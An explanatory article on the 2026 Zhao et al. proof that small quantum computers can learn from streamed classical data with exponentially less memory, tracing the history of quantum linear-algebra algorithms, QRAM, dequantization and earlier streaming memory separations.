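# The 2026 proof that small quantum computers can save memory in machine learning

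## What the April 2026 preprint proved

Quantum machine learning is the study of whether quantum computers can help with tasks such as sorting texts into categories or finding the main patterns in a large table of measurements. Much of the field has looked for gains in speed (The Quantum Insider, *Study Finds Exponential Quantum Advantage in Machine Learning Tasks*, 2026). The April 2026 preprint *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* proved a saving in memory instead. Its seven authors are Haimeng Zhao, Alexander Zlokapa, Hartmut Neven, Ryan Babbush, John Preskill, Jarrod McClean and Hsin-Yuan Huang. They work at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), Google Quantum AI, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the company Oratomic.

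Zhao and colleagues studied computers that receive ordinary, "classical" data one random sample at a time and discard each sample after using it once. A sample might be a film review labelled positive or negative. At the end, the computer has to answer a question that depends on the data as a whole, such as whether a new review is positive. They proved that a quantum computer can do this with a memory that barely grows as the problem grows, while a classical computer that gets as many samples fails unless its memory grows nearly in step with the problem. The proof covers three tasks: solving large systems of linear equations, sorting items into two classes, and dimension reduction, which replaces the thousands of numbers that describe each item with a few that capture most of the variation.

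The memory result does not depend on an unproven conjecture, as most claims of quantum advantage do. Fast quantum factoring, for example, is an advantage only if no fast classical method exists, and nobody has proved that. The memory theorem allows the classical machine unlimited computing time, and it would hold even if classical computers turned out to be able to do efficiently everything that quantum computers can.

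### Qubits and measurement

A bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition of the two, a combination in which each possibility carries a weight, its amplitude. More generally, as de Wolf (2011), in *Quantum Computing*, sets out, a system with N mutually exclusive classical states has a quantum state of the form

|φ⟩ = α₀|0⟩ + α₁|1⟩ + … + α_(N−1)|N−1⟩,

where the complex number αᵢ is the amplitude of state i. Two qubits have four classical states (00, 01, 10 and 11) and so four amplitudes, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Twenty qubits already have about a million amplitudes, and sixty have about 10¹⁸.

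Nobody can read those amplitudes directly. A measurement produces just one of the classical states, and the probability of getting state i is |αᵢ|². This is called the Born rule. For example, a qubit with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0 with probability 0.36 and 1 with probability 0.64. The measurement leaves the qubit in the state that came up, and the original amplitudes are lost. Before the measurement, a quantum computer can make amplitudes add up or cancel, which is called interference. A quantum algorithm arranges this interference so that the right answer becomes a likely outcome.

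Real devices also make errors. Quantum error correction spreads the information of one qubit over many physical qubits, which together form one far more reliable logical qubit. Michael Newman, an error-correction researcher at Google Quantum AI, told Quanta Magazine that this is the only known way to build a large-scale quantum computer. Earlier methods need hundreds of physical qubits for each logical qubit, according to Pasadena Now's *Caltech Scientists Discover Quantum Computers Could Need a Fraction of the Hardware* (2026). Zhao and colleagues count logical qubits throughout, so a machine with sixty of them would need more than ten thousand physical qubits under those earlier methods.

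### Holevo's bound

A few qubits have so many amplitudes that a quantum computer can seem like a very dense hard disk. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, estimated for Quanta Magazine (2018) that 60 qubits could encode as much data as humanity produces in a year, and that 300 could encode all the classical information in the observable universe. Both estimates assume one bit per amplitude.

In 1973 Alexander Holevo proved a limit on how much data can be retrieved from qubits. If a sender encodes a message in n qubits and hands them over, no measurement can give the receiver more than n classical bits of information about the message. At most 60 bits, or about seven characters of plain text, can therefore be retrieved from Lloyd's 60 qubits.

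This seems to rule out a large memory saving. Twenty qubits have enough amplitudes to give each entry in a dataset of a million yes-or-no entries its own, but at most 20 of the million bits can be recovered, no more than 20 ordinary bits could hold. Zhao and colleagues also cite work by John Watrous from 1999 and 2003, which showed that a classical machine with the whole dataset in storage can simulate a small quantum computer using little extra memory. Quantum memory offers no large saving in that case, so the result depends on discarding the samples.

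The saving is consistent with Holevo's bound because it applies to answering a chosen question about the data, not to storing the data. Whether a new review is positive is a single bit, and the bound allows sixty qubits to deliver a single bit. The classical half of the theorem is still surprising, since one might have expected a small classical memory to deliver one bit as well.

### The theorem in symbols

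Machine size means the most memory a machine uses at any moment, counted in logical qubits for a quantum machine and in stored numbers for a classical one. The theorems describe how machine size and the number of samples grow with N, the size of the problem. For linear equations, N is the number of unknowns. Computer scientists describe such growth with a shorthand that ignores constant factors and small values of N. For each symbol, the table gives one example of a quantity that fits it when N is a million. Logarithms are to base 2, so log N is about 20.

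| Notation | Meaning, once N is large | Example at N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| O(N) | at most some constant times N | 3N = 3 million |
| Ω(N) | at least some constant times N | N/10 = 100,000 |
| Õ(N) | at most N times some fixed power of log N | N(log N)² ≈ 400 million |
| poly(log N), or polylogarithmic | at most some fixed power of log N | (log N)² ≈ 400 |
| superpoly(N), or superpolynomial | more than every fixed power of N | N^(log N) ≈ 10¹²⁰ |

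By the theorem for linear equations, a quantum computer of size poly(log N) can solve the task with Õ(N) samples, and no classical machine of size O(N^0.99) can. Any constant exponent below 1 would do in place of 0.99. At N = 1,000,000, N^0.99 is about 871,000, so, constants aside, the theorem excludes even classical machines that come fairly close to holding one number per unknown. The gap is "exponential" because N equals 2 to the power log N, so the classical machine has to grow exponentially in log N, while the quantum machine grows only as a power of log N.

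Classification and dimension reduction involve two sizes, the number of items N and the number of features D that describe each item (in a film review, the words it might contain). The number of samples is still Õ(N), but memory depends on D. The quantum machine needs size poly(log D), while a classical machine of size O(D^0.99) fails.

The gap between the quantum and classical machine sizes is nearly as large as it can be. A classical machine of size Õ(N) can store the full dataset of a linear system and simulate the quantum computer, and the theorem rules out classical machines almost that large.

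These results assume that both machines are limited to the same number of samples. Zhao and colleagues also study dynamic tasks, in which new data replace the old at intervals while the answer stays about the same. For example, film reviewers might change their vocabulary but not what they mean by a good film. The quantum machine still needs only Õ(N) samples for these tasks, while a classical machine below the size threshold needs superpoly(N), so for large N it would effectively never finish.

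These results apply only to data that are sparse, meaning that most entries are zero, and numerically well behaved, meaning that small errors in the input do not cause large errors in the solution. The impossibility result is also a worst-case statement. A classical machine that is too small must fail on some dataset that meets these conditions, but it may succeed on others, and the theorem does not determine whether it would fail on a given collection of film reviews.

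### Where "fewer than 60 logical qubits" comes from

The preprint's most widely repeated result in April 2026 came from numerical tests and is not part of any theorem. Using particular datasets, including film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells, Zhao and colleagues found that their method would need ten thousand to a million times less memory than the classical methods they compared it with, using fewer than 60 logical qubits. Their abstract describes the proof and these tests in consecutive sentences, and several retellings combined the two. Quantum Computing Report described a "rigorous proof" about a processor of polylogarithmic size and gave approximately 60 logical qubits as the example. The Substack newsletter amithagar likewise reported that Zhao and colleagues had proved the advantage for a machine with fewer than 60.

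A theorem about growth cannot give a number like that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the quantum machine needed (log N)⁵ qubits. That is polylogarithmic, so the theorem would hold. At N = 1,000,000, the machine would need about 3 million qubits, more than the million numbers in a complete classical list. At N = 10¹², it would need about 100 million qubits, against roughly 760 billion numbers for a classical machine. The theorem guarantees that the quantum machine needs less memory once N is large enough, but finding out how large requires counting qubits for a specific algorithm and dataset.

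Zhao and colleagues counted the qubits separately, using a formula tailored to the tests and tighter than the general bounds in their proofs. With this formula, doubling both the number of items and the number of features adds only about two qubits, so the totals stay low. They did not run the circuits, and classical computers cannot simulate deep circuits on some 60 logical qubits. Instead, they relied on their proof that the quantum algorithm converges to a known mathematical solution, and computed that solution directly.

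The tests also support a weaker claim about classical machines than the theorem does. The theorem rules out every classical machine below a certain size, while the tests compare the quantum method with only a handful of general-purpose classical algorithms. Zhao and colleagues leave methods tuned to a particular dataset for later work. A classical method that needed less memory for film reviews could shrink the measured gap without contradicting the theorem. The tests also count one logical qubit as equal to one stored number. The measured gap is four to six orders of magnitude, and counting a few hundred physical qubits for each logical one would narrow it by two or three orders but not close it.

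In *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a post on the Caltech blog Quantum Frontiers, Zhao wrote that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but that seeing this would also take a dataset and a processing time on the scale of the universe. The preprint suggests only that hundreds of logical qubits could beat extremely large classical systems, based on an extrapolation that ignores the exponential growth in running time.

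Sixty logical qubits is a plausible number on its own. A team from IBM and the University of Chicago has run 70 while protecting them from errors, according to UChicago News' *IBM, UChicago demonstrate ‘quantum advantage,’ outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer*. But that experiment used only a few thousand logical operations, and the method in the preprint applies at least one operation for every sample it reads.

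### Samples and quantum queries

How the quantum computer accesses the data matters as much as its size. For example, in a set of a million numbered film reviews, f(x) could be 1 if review x is positive and 0 if not. A sample is one pair (x, f(x)) for a randomly chosen x. A quantum query instead takes a superposition over all million values of x, which fits in 20 qubits, and acts on all of them in a single step according to f(x). One common form, the phase oracle, flips the sign of the amplitude of x when f(x) = 1 and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

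Flipping a sign does not change |αᵢ|², so measuring right after the query would return a random review number and no information about its label. The signs matter when the algorithm later makes the amplitudes interfere, because they determine which amplitudes cancel. For some questions about f, a few quantum queries can replace a very large number of classical look-ups.

Ordinary data come as samples. Zhao remarked in Quantum Frontiers that nobody can read the reviews of a million users all at once in superposition. Many earlier algorithms assumed special hardware that would hold the entire dataset and answer quantum queries about it, which gives up the memory saving from the start. The preprint's method, quantum oracle sketching, builds an approximate query from the stream of samples, applying one small rotation to the quantum state for each sample. The number of samples needed rises with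 the square of the number of queries, so for the same overall error, an algorithm that makes ten queries needs about a hundred times as many samples as one that makes a single query. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can do better.

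## Why loading classical data held back quantum machine learning, 2008 to 2025

Much of machine learning comes down to solving linear equations of the form Ax = b for a vector x, where the matrix A and the vector b come from the data. In *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008) showed that a quantum computer can handle N equations in N unknowns in time that grows with log N, while general classical methods take time that grows at least in proportion to N. The algorithm appeared in print in 2009 and inspired most of the hope for quantum machine learning in the following decade.

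The algorithm starts from a quantum state whose amplitudes are the entries of b. It splits this state into components along the eigenvectors of A, the directions in which A only stretches or shrinks a vector. For each component, it records the eigenvalue, the factor by which A scales it. To solve the equations, the algorithm undoes this scaling by dividing each component by its eigenvalue. The amplitudes of the resulting state are proportional to the entries of x.

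For example, the equations x₁ = 0.6 and x₂/2 = 0.8 have a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 1/2. The right-hand side, b, fits in one qubit with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8. Dividing each amplitude by its eigenvalue gives the solution, 0.6 and 1.6. Quantum operations cannot lengthen a state, so the division works with a probability of only 73% in this example. An extra qubit shows whether it worked, and if it didn't, the computer tries again.

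The running time is roughly log(N)·s²κ²/ε, where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row, κ (the condition number) is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and ε is the error allowed. The gain is exponential only for sparse, well-conditioned systems, which the 2026 theorem also requires. There is good reason to think the gain is real for these systems, because Harrow and colleagues showed how to rewrite any quantum computation as one of them. An equally fast classical method could therefore efficiently simulate every quantum computer.

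Hundreds of algorithms for machine learning, optimization and linear algebra followed, according to *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025). In *Quantum support vector machine for big data classification* (2013), Rebentrost, Mohseni and Lloyd gave a quantum version of the support vector machine, which separates two classes of items by the boundary with the widest margin. Its running time was logarithmic in both the number of training examples and the number of features. The same three researchers also proposed a quantum version of principal component analysis, the standard method of dimension reduction. *Quantum Recommendation Systems* (2016), by Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash, added an algorithm for suggesting products to customers.

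All of these algorithms needed the data in quantum form. Harrow and colleagues assumed fast ways to prepare the state for b and compute the nonzero entries of any row of A. A short formula for the entries is enough for that, and some problems in physics have one, but a collection of film reviews does not. The support vector machine needed quantum queries to the training data, and the principal-component algorithm took quantum states encoding the data as input. Kerenidis and Prakash went further than most by specifying a data structure from which a quantum computer could prepare its states, but the computer still had to read that structure in superposition.

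### The cost of loading N bits

N bits can form 2^N possible datasets, and a quantum query has to act differently for each. A single gate, chosen from a fixed set, can account for only a limited number of these differences. Loading N arbitrary bits therefore takes about N gates, as Zhao and colleagues explain in their review of the obstacles. If every query takes N steps, an algorithm that needs only log N queries loses its exponential speedup.

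Quantum random access memory (QRAM) is proposed hardware that would perform those gates in parallel. In one common design, a tree of switches routes the query to the stored data. For a million entries the tree has 20 levels, so a query could finish in a few dozen steps. But a query in superposition goes to every address at once, so it involves all of the roughly one million switches, and each switch needs at least one qubit. The switches also must not leave any trace of which address the query went to, because that would destroy the superposition.

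The alternative is a circuit called quantum read-only memory (QROM), which performs the gates one after another on a few qubits. It runs on an ordinary error-corrected quantum computer, but a classical computer has to store the list of gates, and for arbitrary data that list is as long as the data.

| For a million stored bits, ignoring constant factors | QRAM | QROM |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per query | 20 | 1,000,000 |
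| Qubits | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Classical bits stored | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

QROM is useful where the tables are small. In one version of the quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, looking up one of 65,536 precomputed values takes about 65,000 of the most resource-intensive gates, while the addition that follows takes more than 8 million. For large datasets, though, neither method saves memory overall.

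A QROM circuit would not need the stored list if an outside source supplied every data item exactly once, because the computer could apply each gate as its item arrived. But quantum oracle sketching works with random samples, in which some items appear several times and others not at all.

### The classical computers that run a QRAM

A QRAM needs classical hardware as well as qubits. Jaques and Rattew (2023) pointed out in *QRAM* that in most quantum technologies a classical controller applies each gate, for example by firing a laser pulse at a qubit. Error correction also requires a classical processor to keep checking and correcting each logical qubit. A QRAM with a million logical qubits would therefore need something like a million classical processors, and Jaques and Rattew asked what those processors could do on their own.

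They studied a broad family of linear-algebra tasks, including solving linear equations, in which the computer applies a degree-k polynomial in a matrix to a vector. They proved that a quantum algorithm needs on the order of k QRAM queries in general. A classical computer can do the same job with k matrix-vector multiplications.

Suppose the matrix has a million rows with ten nonzero entries each, so the QRAM has ten million logical qubits and about ten million processors. If each processor holds one entry, all of them can multiply at once and then add up their results in a few rounds. Multiplying the whole matrix once then takes about as long as one QRAM query, which removes the quantum advantage. Jaques and Rattew found one possible exception, for sparse matrices, in a regime where the total length of wire limits the classical machine but the travel time of signals does not. They considered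 this the least realistic regime they examined.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in a footnote to *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* that the speedup is genuine only if the QRAM is "passive", meaning that it works without a separate processor for each number it stores. The essay appeared in Nature Physics as *Read the fine print* (2015).

A passive QRAM would let the query travel through the device without outside control, somewhat as light passes through a lens. This rules out active error correction, so every component would need an extremely low error rate. Jaques and Rattew concluded that no existing proposal is likely to give a passive QRAM that can scale while using few resources. They accepted that their objections matter much less for a memory of about a million bits, where even a full circuit is practical.

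Dalzell, Gilyén and colleagues (2025), in *A distillation-teleportation protocol for fault-tolerant QRAM*, answered part of this critique. They acknowledged the difficulty, citing an estimate that an error-corrected QRAM circuit for 8 gigabytes of data would need quadrillions of physical qubits. In their protocol, a separate, noisy QRAM device produces many flawed copies of a quantum state that encodes the dataset. An ordinary error-corrected quantum computer distils these into one good copy and uses it to perform the query by teleportation, which uses measurements to transfer an operation onto other qubits.

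The measurement results are random, so the query contains an error. Dalzell and colleagues showed that this error is itself a QRAM query to a dataset that a classical computer can calculate from the original data and the measurement results. The computer loads this new dataset into the device and repeats the procedure. For a million entries, no error remains after 20 rounds. The number of error-corrected qubits and gates grows only as a power of log N, and the method works even if the noisy device is quite unreliable.

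However, the classical computer has to rewrite the whole dataset in every round. Dalzell and colleagues found that this takes about as much work as multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, and a modest number of such multiplications is usually enough to solve a well-behaved sparse system classically. They wrote that for a generic system of this kind, it would be more efficient to solve the problem on the classical computer. They saw more promise where a small dataset determines a much larger matrix, for instance because the matrix's entries repeat.

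The protocol also needs a passive device, and nobody has a fully convincing design for one. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) lists underdeveloped QRAM among the main obstacles to quantum deep learning. Researchers have kept working on protecting the switches from errors, but the design in *Error-Corrected QRAM Queries with One-Fault-Tolerant CSWAP Gates* (Xu, Hann and Wiebe, 2026) still uses a number of qubits proportional to N.

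### Reading out the answer

Even with an efficient QRAM, the linear-systems algorithm would face the readout problem, because it ends with a quantum state rather than a list of numbers. Measuring that state returns the position of one entry in the solution x. If x has a million entries of similar size, any particular position comes up about once in a million runs. Learning the value of one chosen entry therefore takes about a million runs, each of which has to load the data again, and the speedup disappears.

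A user can quickly learn some overall property of x, such as the position of an unusually large entry or how closely x matches another known vector. From the start, Harrow and colleagues presented the algorithm as a way to estimate a feature of the solution, for example to check whether two random processes settle into similar long-run states.

Readout matters less when the goal is to save memory because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a classical machine with very little memory faces the same limit. Their quantum machine still has to recover the signs that an ordinary measurement loses, so they developed a separate readout method for this.

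In his 2015 essay, Aaronson was most concerned about how these restrictions affect the comparison with classical computers. If the quantum algorithm only estimates certain features of certain systems, a classical algorithm only has to do the same, and it might also be fast. His example was a 2013 quantum algorithm that decides which of two clusters a new item belongs to. With m items per cluster, n numbers per item and error ε, it takes about log(mn)/ε steps. If the numbers are similar enough in size for a QRAM to prepare the states easily, random sampling on a classical computer takes about log(mn)/ε² steps. For an error of 1%, the classical method is about a hundred times slower, and this gap does not grow with the size of the data.

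### Tang's classical algorithm for recommendations

Kerenidis and Prakash's recommendation algorithm seemed to avoid these problems. It included its own data structure, and it output a single product to recommend, so readout was not a problem. In his survey *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018), John Preskill described the algorithm as offering a significant speedup for a real-world application, but noted that nobody had a convincing argument that a classical computer could not do as well.

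Aaronson asked Ewin Tang, an undergraduate in Austin, to prove that no classical algorithm could solve the recommendation problem quickly. As Aaronson recounts in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*, Tang tried for a year and then found a fast classical algorithm. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) starts from the data structure that Kerenidis and Prakash had used. The structure has a tree for each customer, with the squares of the customer's scores at the bottom. Each branching point holds the sum of the squares below it.

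Suppose a customer's scores for four products are (3, 0, 4, 0). The squares are 9, 0, 16 and 0, which add up to 25. A quantum computer can use the tree to prepare a state with amplitudes 0.6, 0, 0.8 and 0. A classical computer can walk down the same tree, choosing each branch with a probability proportional to its sum. It reaches the first product with probability 9/25 = 0.36 and the third with probability 16/25 = 0.64, the same probabilities that measuring the quantum state would give.

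The classical computer can also look up any score, including its sign, and the length of the whole vector (here 5). Tang called this combination sample and query access. Tang argued that an algorithm with quantum access to its data should be compared with a classical algorithm that has sample and query access, because anyone who could build the quantum access could normally build the classical access too.

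Samples and look-ups are enough to estimate the inner product of two vectors x and y, the sum of the products of their matching entries, without reading either vector in full. The computer samples a position s from x, looks up the two entries there and calculates

Z = y_s · ‖x‖² / x_s,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. With x = (3, 0, 4, 0) and y = (1, 2, 1, 5), Z is 25/3 with probability 0.36 and 25/4 with probability 0.64. Its average is 3 + 4 = 7, the correct inner product. Averaging about 1/ε² such values gives an error of roughly ε‖x‖‖y‖, whether the vectors have four entries or four billion.

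The recommendation problem also rests on the assumption that customers fall into a small number k of types. The full table of preferences is then close to a matrix of rank k, meaning that k basic patterns of taste nearly reproduce it. Tang's algorithm samples a few customers, favouring those with large scores, and then a few products from their rows. It uses a method that Frieze, Kannan and Vempala had developed years earlier to describe the main patterns of the full table from this small sample. It then uses inner products to estimate how well a given customer fits each pattern, and draws a product from the corresponding mixture of the sampled rows.

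The running time of Tang's classical algorithm grows with the logarithm of the numbers of customers and products, as the quantum algorithm's does, so the quantum algorithm no longer had an exponential speedup. But the other factors in the classical running time were enormous. In a 2019 revision of the paper, one was about k¹², where k is the number of customer types, so ten types gave a factor of about 10¹². Later work reduced these exponents, as Tang had expected.

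Researchers call this removal of a quantum speedup dequantization. Tang (2019), in *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling*, listed classical counterparts to quantum algorithms for principal component analysis, low-rank linear systems and a form of clustering, and suggested that most linear-algebra problems with only a few important directions would also be dequantized.

Sampling fails when the answer depends on the Fourier transform of the data, because each entry of the transform depends on all the original entries. It has also not worked so far for sparse systems of high rank, which the 2008 algorithm can handle. Dalzell and colleagues consider an exponential speedup still possible for these systems, provided that QRAM requires few resources.

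### The speedup that is left

By 2023 the gap between the best quantum and dequantized algorithms had narrowed to a fourth power. With the condition number and the accuracy fixed, the quantum algorithms need about ρ queries and the classical ones about ρ⁴, where ρ is roughly the square root of the number of important directions in the matrix. For a hundred important directions, that is about 10 queries against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

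*The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves that no classical algorithm with this kind of access can do substantially better in the worst case. The AI model GPT-6.1 Sol found the central proof. For linear equations, the hard cases are dense matrices with about ρ² rows, and so about ρ⁴ entries. On these matrices, the classical algorithm can hardly improve on reading every entry.

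A better classical algorithm, using ρ² queries, would have left only a quadratic speedup. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that earlier estimates suggest this would be too small to make up for the overhead of error correction on early machines, while a fourth-power speedup is considerably more promising. But these speedups are counted in queries, on the assumption that each query takes few resources. Jaques and Rattew argue that the polynomial speedups also disappear if a QRAM needs a processor for every few qubits.

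Zhao and colleagues show that a polynomial saving in queries, if better than quadratic, can lead to an exponential saving in memory. For that reason, they suggest going back to dequantized algorithms.

### Ways around the loading problem

Some researchers did prove quantum advantages for learning from classical data, usually by assuming that a problem such as factoring is hard for classical computers. They built that problem into the learning task, so that only a machine able to solve it could classify the data correctly. These proofs give little indication of whether quantum computers would help with ordinary tasks such as classifying film reviews.

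Others tried variational circuits, whose settings a classical computer tunes much as it trains a neural network. Training depends on the gradient, which indicates how to change the settings to improve the result. In many of these circuits, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, and training can also get stuck in one of exponentially many poor solutions. Researchers still disagree about whether the circuits that do train well can do anything that a classical computer could not simulate.

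Harrow (2020), in *Small quantum computers and large classical data sets*, proposed leaving the data on the classical computer. A classical program picks a coreset, a small set of weighted data points that any model fits about as well as it fits the full dataset. The quantum computer then searches for the best model using only the coreset. It needs no QRAM because it explores only the set of possible models in superposition, and a short formula can describe that set.

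Suppose there are a million data points and 10¹² possible models. Checking every model against every point takes 10¹⁸ evaluations. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, takes a number of steps proportional to the square root of the number of candidates, which is about a million steps here. Each step still has to go through all the data, so the total is about 10¹² evaluations. With a coreset of 1,000 points, the total falls to about 10⁹, plus the classical work of building the coreset, which often takes time roughly proportional to the size of the data.

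Coresets also speed up the classical search, from 10¹⁸ evaluations to 10¹⁵ in this example, so the quantum computer's speed advantage stays at a factor of a million. That advantage comes from Grover's algorithm and is at most quadratic. The approach also works only for problems that have a good small coreset. Harrow showed how to apply it to clustering, logistic regression and several other tasks, and *Big data applications on small quantum computers* (2024) describes later tests on clustering. The classical computer still has to store the whole dataset, even though the quantum computer can be small.

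## Earlier proofs that quantum machines can save memory, 1999 to 2025

While most researchers in quantum machine learning looked for speed, a smaller group in theoretical computer science studied memory. Their problems were further from practical use, but they could prove their results outright. By contrast, proving that no classical computer can factor large numbers quickly would mean ruling out every possible fast program. Gavinsky, Kempe and colleagues point out in *Exponential separation for one-way quantum communication complexity, with applications to cryptography* (2007) that such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, the long-standing conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

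Memory is easier to reason about because a small memory has few states. Suppose a machine with 10 bits of memory has read the first 20 bits of a stream. About a million 20-bit strings are possible, but the memory has only 1,024 states, so on average about a thousand strings lead to each state. From then on, the machine has to treat all the strings that led to the same state alike. If the right answer depends on a difference between them, the machine will sometimes be wrong, however long it computes.

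Researchers usually describe this as a communication problem. Alice sees the first part of the data and sends Bob a single message, which represents the memory's contents. Bob sees the rest of the data and has to give the answer. If they cannot succeed with a message shorter than c bits, no machine with fewer than c bits of memory can succeed either.

### Watrous's limit

The argument fails if the machine can reread the first part. The standard theory of memory use, described in *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008), allows this. The input sits on a read-only tape, and only the working memory counts. In *On quantum and classical space-bounded processes with algebraic transition amplitudes* (1999), John Watrous showed that in this setting a classical machine with O(s²) bits can simulate any quantum machine with memory of size s, no matter how long the quantum machine runs. For 60 qubits,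 that is about 3,600 bits, ignoring constants.

That is far too little memory to write down all the amplitudes, but a simplified version of the simulation shows how the classical machine can avoid doing so. To find the amplitude for getting from one state to another in T steps, the machine adds up the contributions of all halfway states. It goes through them one at a time, and computes each half of the route by splitting it again in the same way. At any moment it needs to store only one halfway state for each level of splitting. Each state takes about s bits and there are log T levels, so a computation of 2^s steps needs about s² bits.

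What a single step does depends on the input, so at the lowest level the machine looks up the same parts of the input again and again. This is extremely slow, but it takes no extra memory as long as the input stays on the tape. If the data arrived as a stream, the machine would first have to store them, and that storage would count toward its memory use.

Some quantum algorithms use quadratically less memory than the best known classical ones when the input is on a tape, according to *Space-bounded quantum state testing via space-efficient quantum singular value transformation* (2023). In 2006, François Le Gall found an exponential memory saving for streamed input.

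In Le Gall's *Exponential Separation of Quantum and Classical Online Space Complexity*, two strings of m bits arrive one after the other, and the whole sequence repeats about √m times. The machine has to decide whether both strings have a 1 in the same position. A quantum machine can hold all m positions in superposition and run one step of Grover's search during each repetition. About √m steps are enough, and the machine needs only O(log m) qubits and bits.

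A classical machine needs on the order of √m bits of memory. If Alice held one string and Bob the other, they would have to exchange about m bits in total to find out whether the strings share a 1. The stream switches between the strings only about √m times, so at some switch the memory must carry at least about √m bits. For strings of a million bits, that is roughly 1,000 bits, ignoring constants. A classical machine can achieve this by checking a new block of 1,000 positions on each repetition. Le Gall called the problem rather artificial, and it depends on the strings arriving in exactly this order.

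### Hidden Matching

Most later results go back to a different problem, Hidden Matching, which Ziv Bar-Yossef, T. S. Jayram and Iordanis Kerenidis introduced in 2004. Alice has N hidden bits, and Bob has a matching, which divides the N positions into pairs. Alice sends Bob a message without knowing the matching. Bob then has to name any one of his pairs and give its parity, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

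Suppose Alice's bits are 0, 1, 1, 1 and Bob's pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 4). Alice puts the four positions in an equal superposition and gives a minus sign to each position whose bit is 1:

|ψ⟩ = ½(|1⟩ − |2⟩ − |3⟩ − |4⟩).

This is called a phase state, and one use of a phase oracle produces it. The state takes two qubits here and log N qubits in general.

Bob first measures which of his pairs the state belongs to, without measuring the position within the pair. Each pair comes up with probability 1/2. If he gets (1, 3), the state becomes (|1⟩ − |3⟩)/√2. He then makes the two amplitudes interfere, so that matching signs lead to one outcome and opposite signs to the other. The signs are opposite, so he learns that bits 1 and 3 differ. If he gets (2, 4), both signs are negative, so he learns that bits 2 and 4 are equal. The answer is always correct, but Bob cannot choose which pair he learns about,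 and the measurement destroys the state.

For a million bits, Alice's message takes 20 qubits. A simple classical method is for Alice to send the bits at k randomly chosen positions, which works if they include both bits of one of Bob's pairs. The probability that she sends both bits of any given pair is about k²/N², and there are N/2 pairs, so the expected number of usable pairs is about k²/(2N). If Alice sends 1,000 bits, the method works about 39% of the time, and if she sends 2,000, it works about 86% of the time. This is an example of the birthday paradox, which also explains why a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday.

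Gavinsky and colleagues used Fourier analysis to prove that it hardly helps Alice to send anything other than individual bits, such as the parities of larger groups. Sending c individual bits reveals the parities of about c²/2 pairs, and no other message of c bits lets Bob predict substantially more. Bob's random matching contains only N/2 of the roughly N²/2 possible pairs, so unless c is at least on the order of √N, he will usually know almost nothing about any of his pairs.

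Gavinsky and colleagues also turned the problem into a yes-or-no question about a stream. Each pair comes with a claimed parity, and the machine has to decide whether the claims are all correct or all wrong. The pairs cover at most half of the positions. If they covered every position, a classical machine could learn something about the answer from one stored bit, the parity of the whole string.

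The quantum machine starts with an equal superposition of all positions. When a bit arrives, the machine flips the sign of that bit's position if the bit is 1. When a pair arrives, the machine measures whether the state lies in that pair. Usually it does not, and the machine continues with the remaining positions. The method needs O(log N) qubits and works whatever order the bits and pairs arrive in, while a classical machine needs Ω(√N) bits in the worst case. However, each bit has to arrive exactly once, because a second flip would undo the first.

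Gavinsky and colleagues applied the gap to cryptography by describing a way to generate secret keys that is safe against an eavesdropper with far fewer than √N bits of memory, but not against one with about log N qubits. Holevo's bound allows this because the eavesdropper needs only a little information, though it must be about the right pair, which becomes known only later.

### Counting triangles and cutting graphs

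Hidden Matching was still a problem designed to prove a gap. In *A Quantum Advantage for a Natural Streaming Problem* (2021), John Kallaugher found a memory saving for a problem computer scientists already studied for its own sake, counting the triangles in a graph. In a social network, for example, a triangle is three people who are all friends with each other. The machine receives the friendships one at a time and has to estimate the number of triangles.

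Kallaugher's quantum machine keeps a superposition of the friendships it has received so far. A new friendship between Ann and Bill completes a triangle with each person who is already friends with both. For each third person, the machine has to check whether that person's friendships with Ann and Bill are both in the superposition, which takes nearly the same measurement as Hidden Matching.

An unsuccessful measurement removes both friendships from the superposition. This does no harm in Hidden Matching, because the pairs never overlap, but in a social network a removed friendship may also be part of the next triangle. Kallaugher solved this by measuring for only a random fraction of the arrivals and using a classical algorithm where this works badly.

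The combination saves less memory. With m friendships, about m triangles and only a few triangles on each friendship, it needs Õ(m^(2/5)) qubits and bits, while a classical machine needs Ω(√m) bits in the worst case. For a million friendships, that is about 250 against 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. (A later paper that Kallaugher co-wrote gives the quantum exponent as 1/3.)

*Exponential Quantum Space Advantage for Approximating Maximum Directed Cut in the Streaming Model* (2023), by Kallaugher, Ojas Parekh and Nadezhda Voronova, then proved an exponential saving. The problem, Max-DiCut, uses a graph whose edges have a direction, such as a record of which accounts follow which. The goal is to divide the n accounts into two groups so that as many edges as possible run from the first group to the second. The machine only has to estimate this largest number, and an α-approximation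 is an estimate between α times the true number and the true number itself.

An account with mostly outgoing arrows probably belongs in the first group, and one with mostly incoming arrows in the second. Kallaugher and colleagues therefore sort accounts into a fixed number of classes by this bias. The number of arrows between each pair of classes is enough to compute a 0.4844-approximation. Their quantum machine estimates these numbers with O((log n)⁵) qubits, while any classical machine that does better than 4/9 (about 0.4444) needs Ω(√n) bits.

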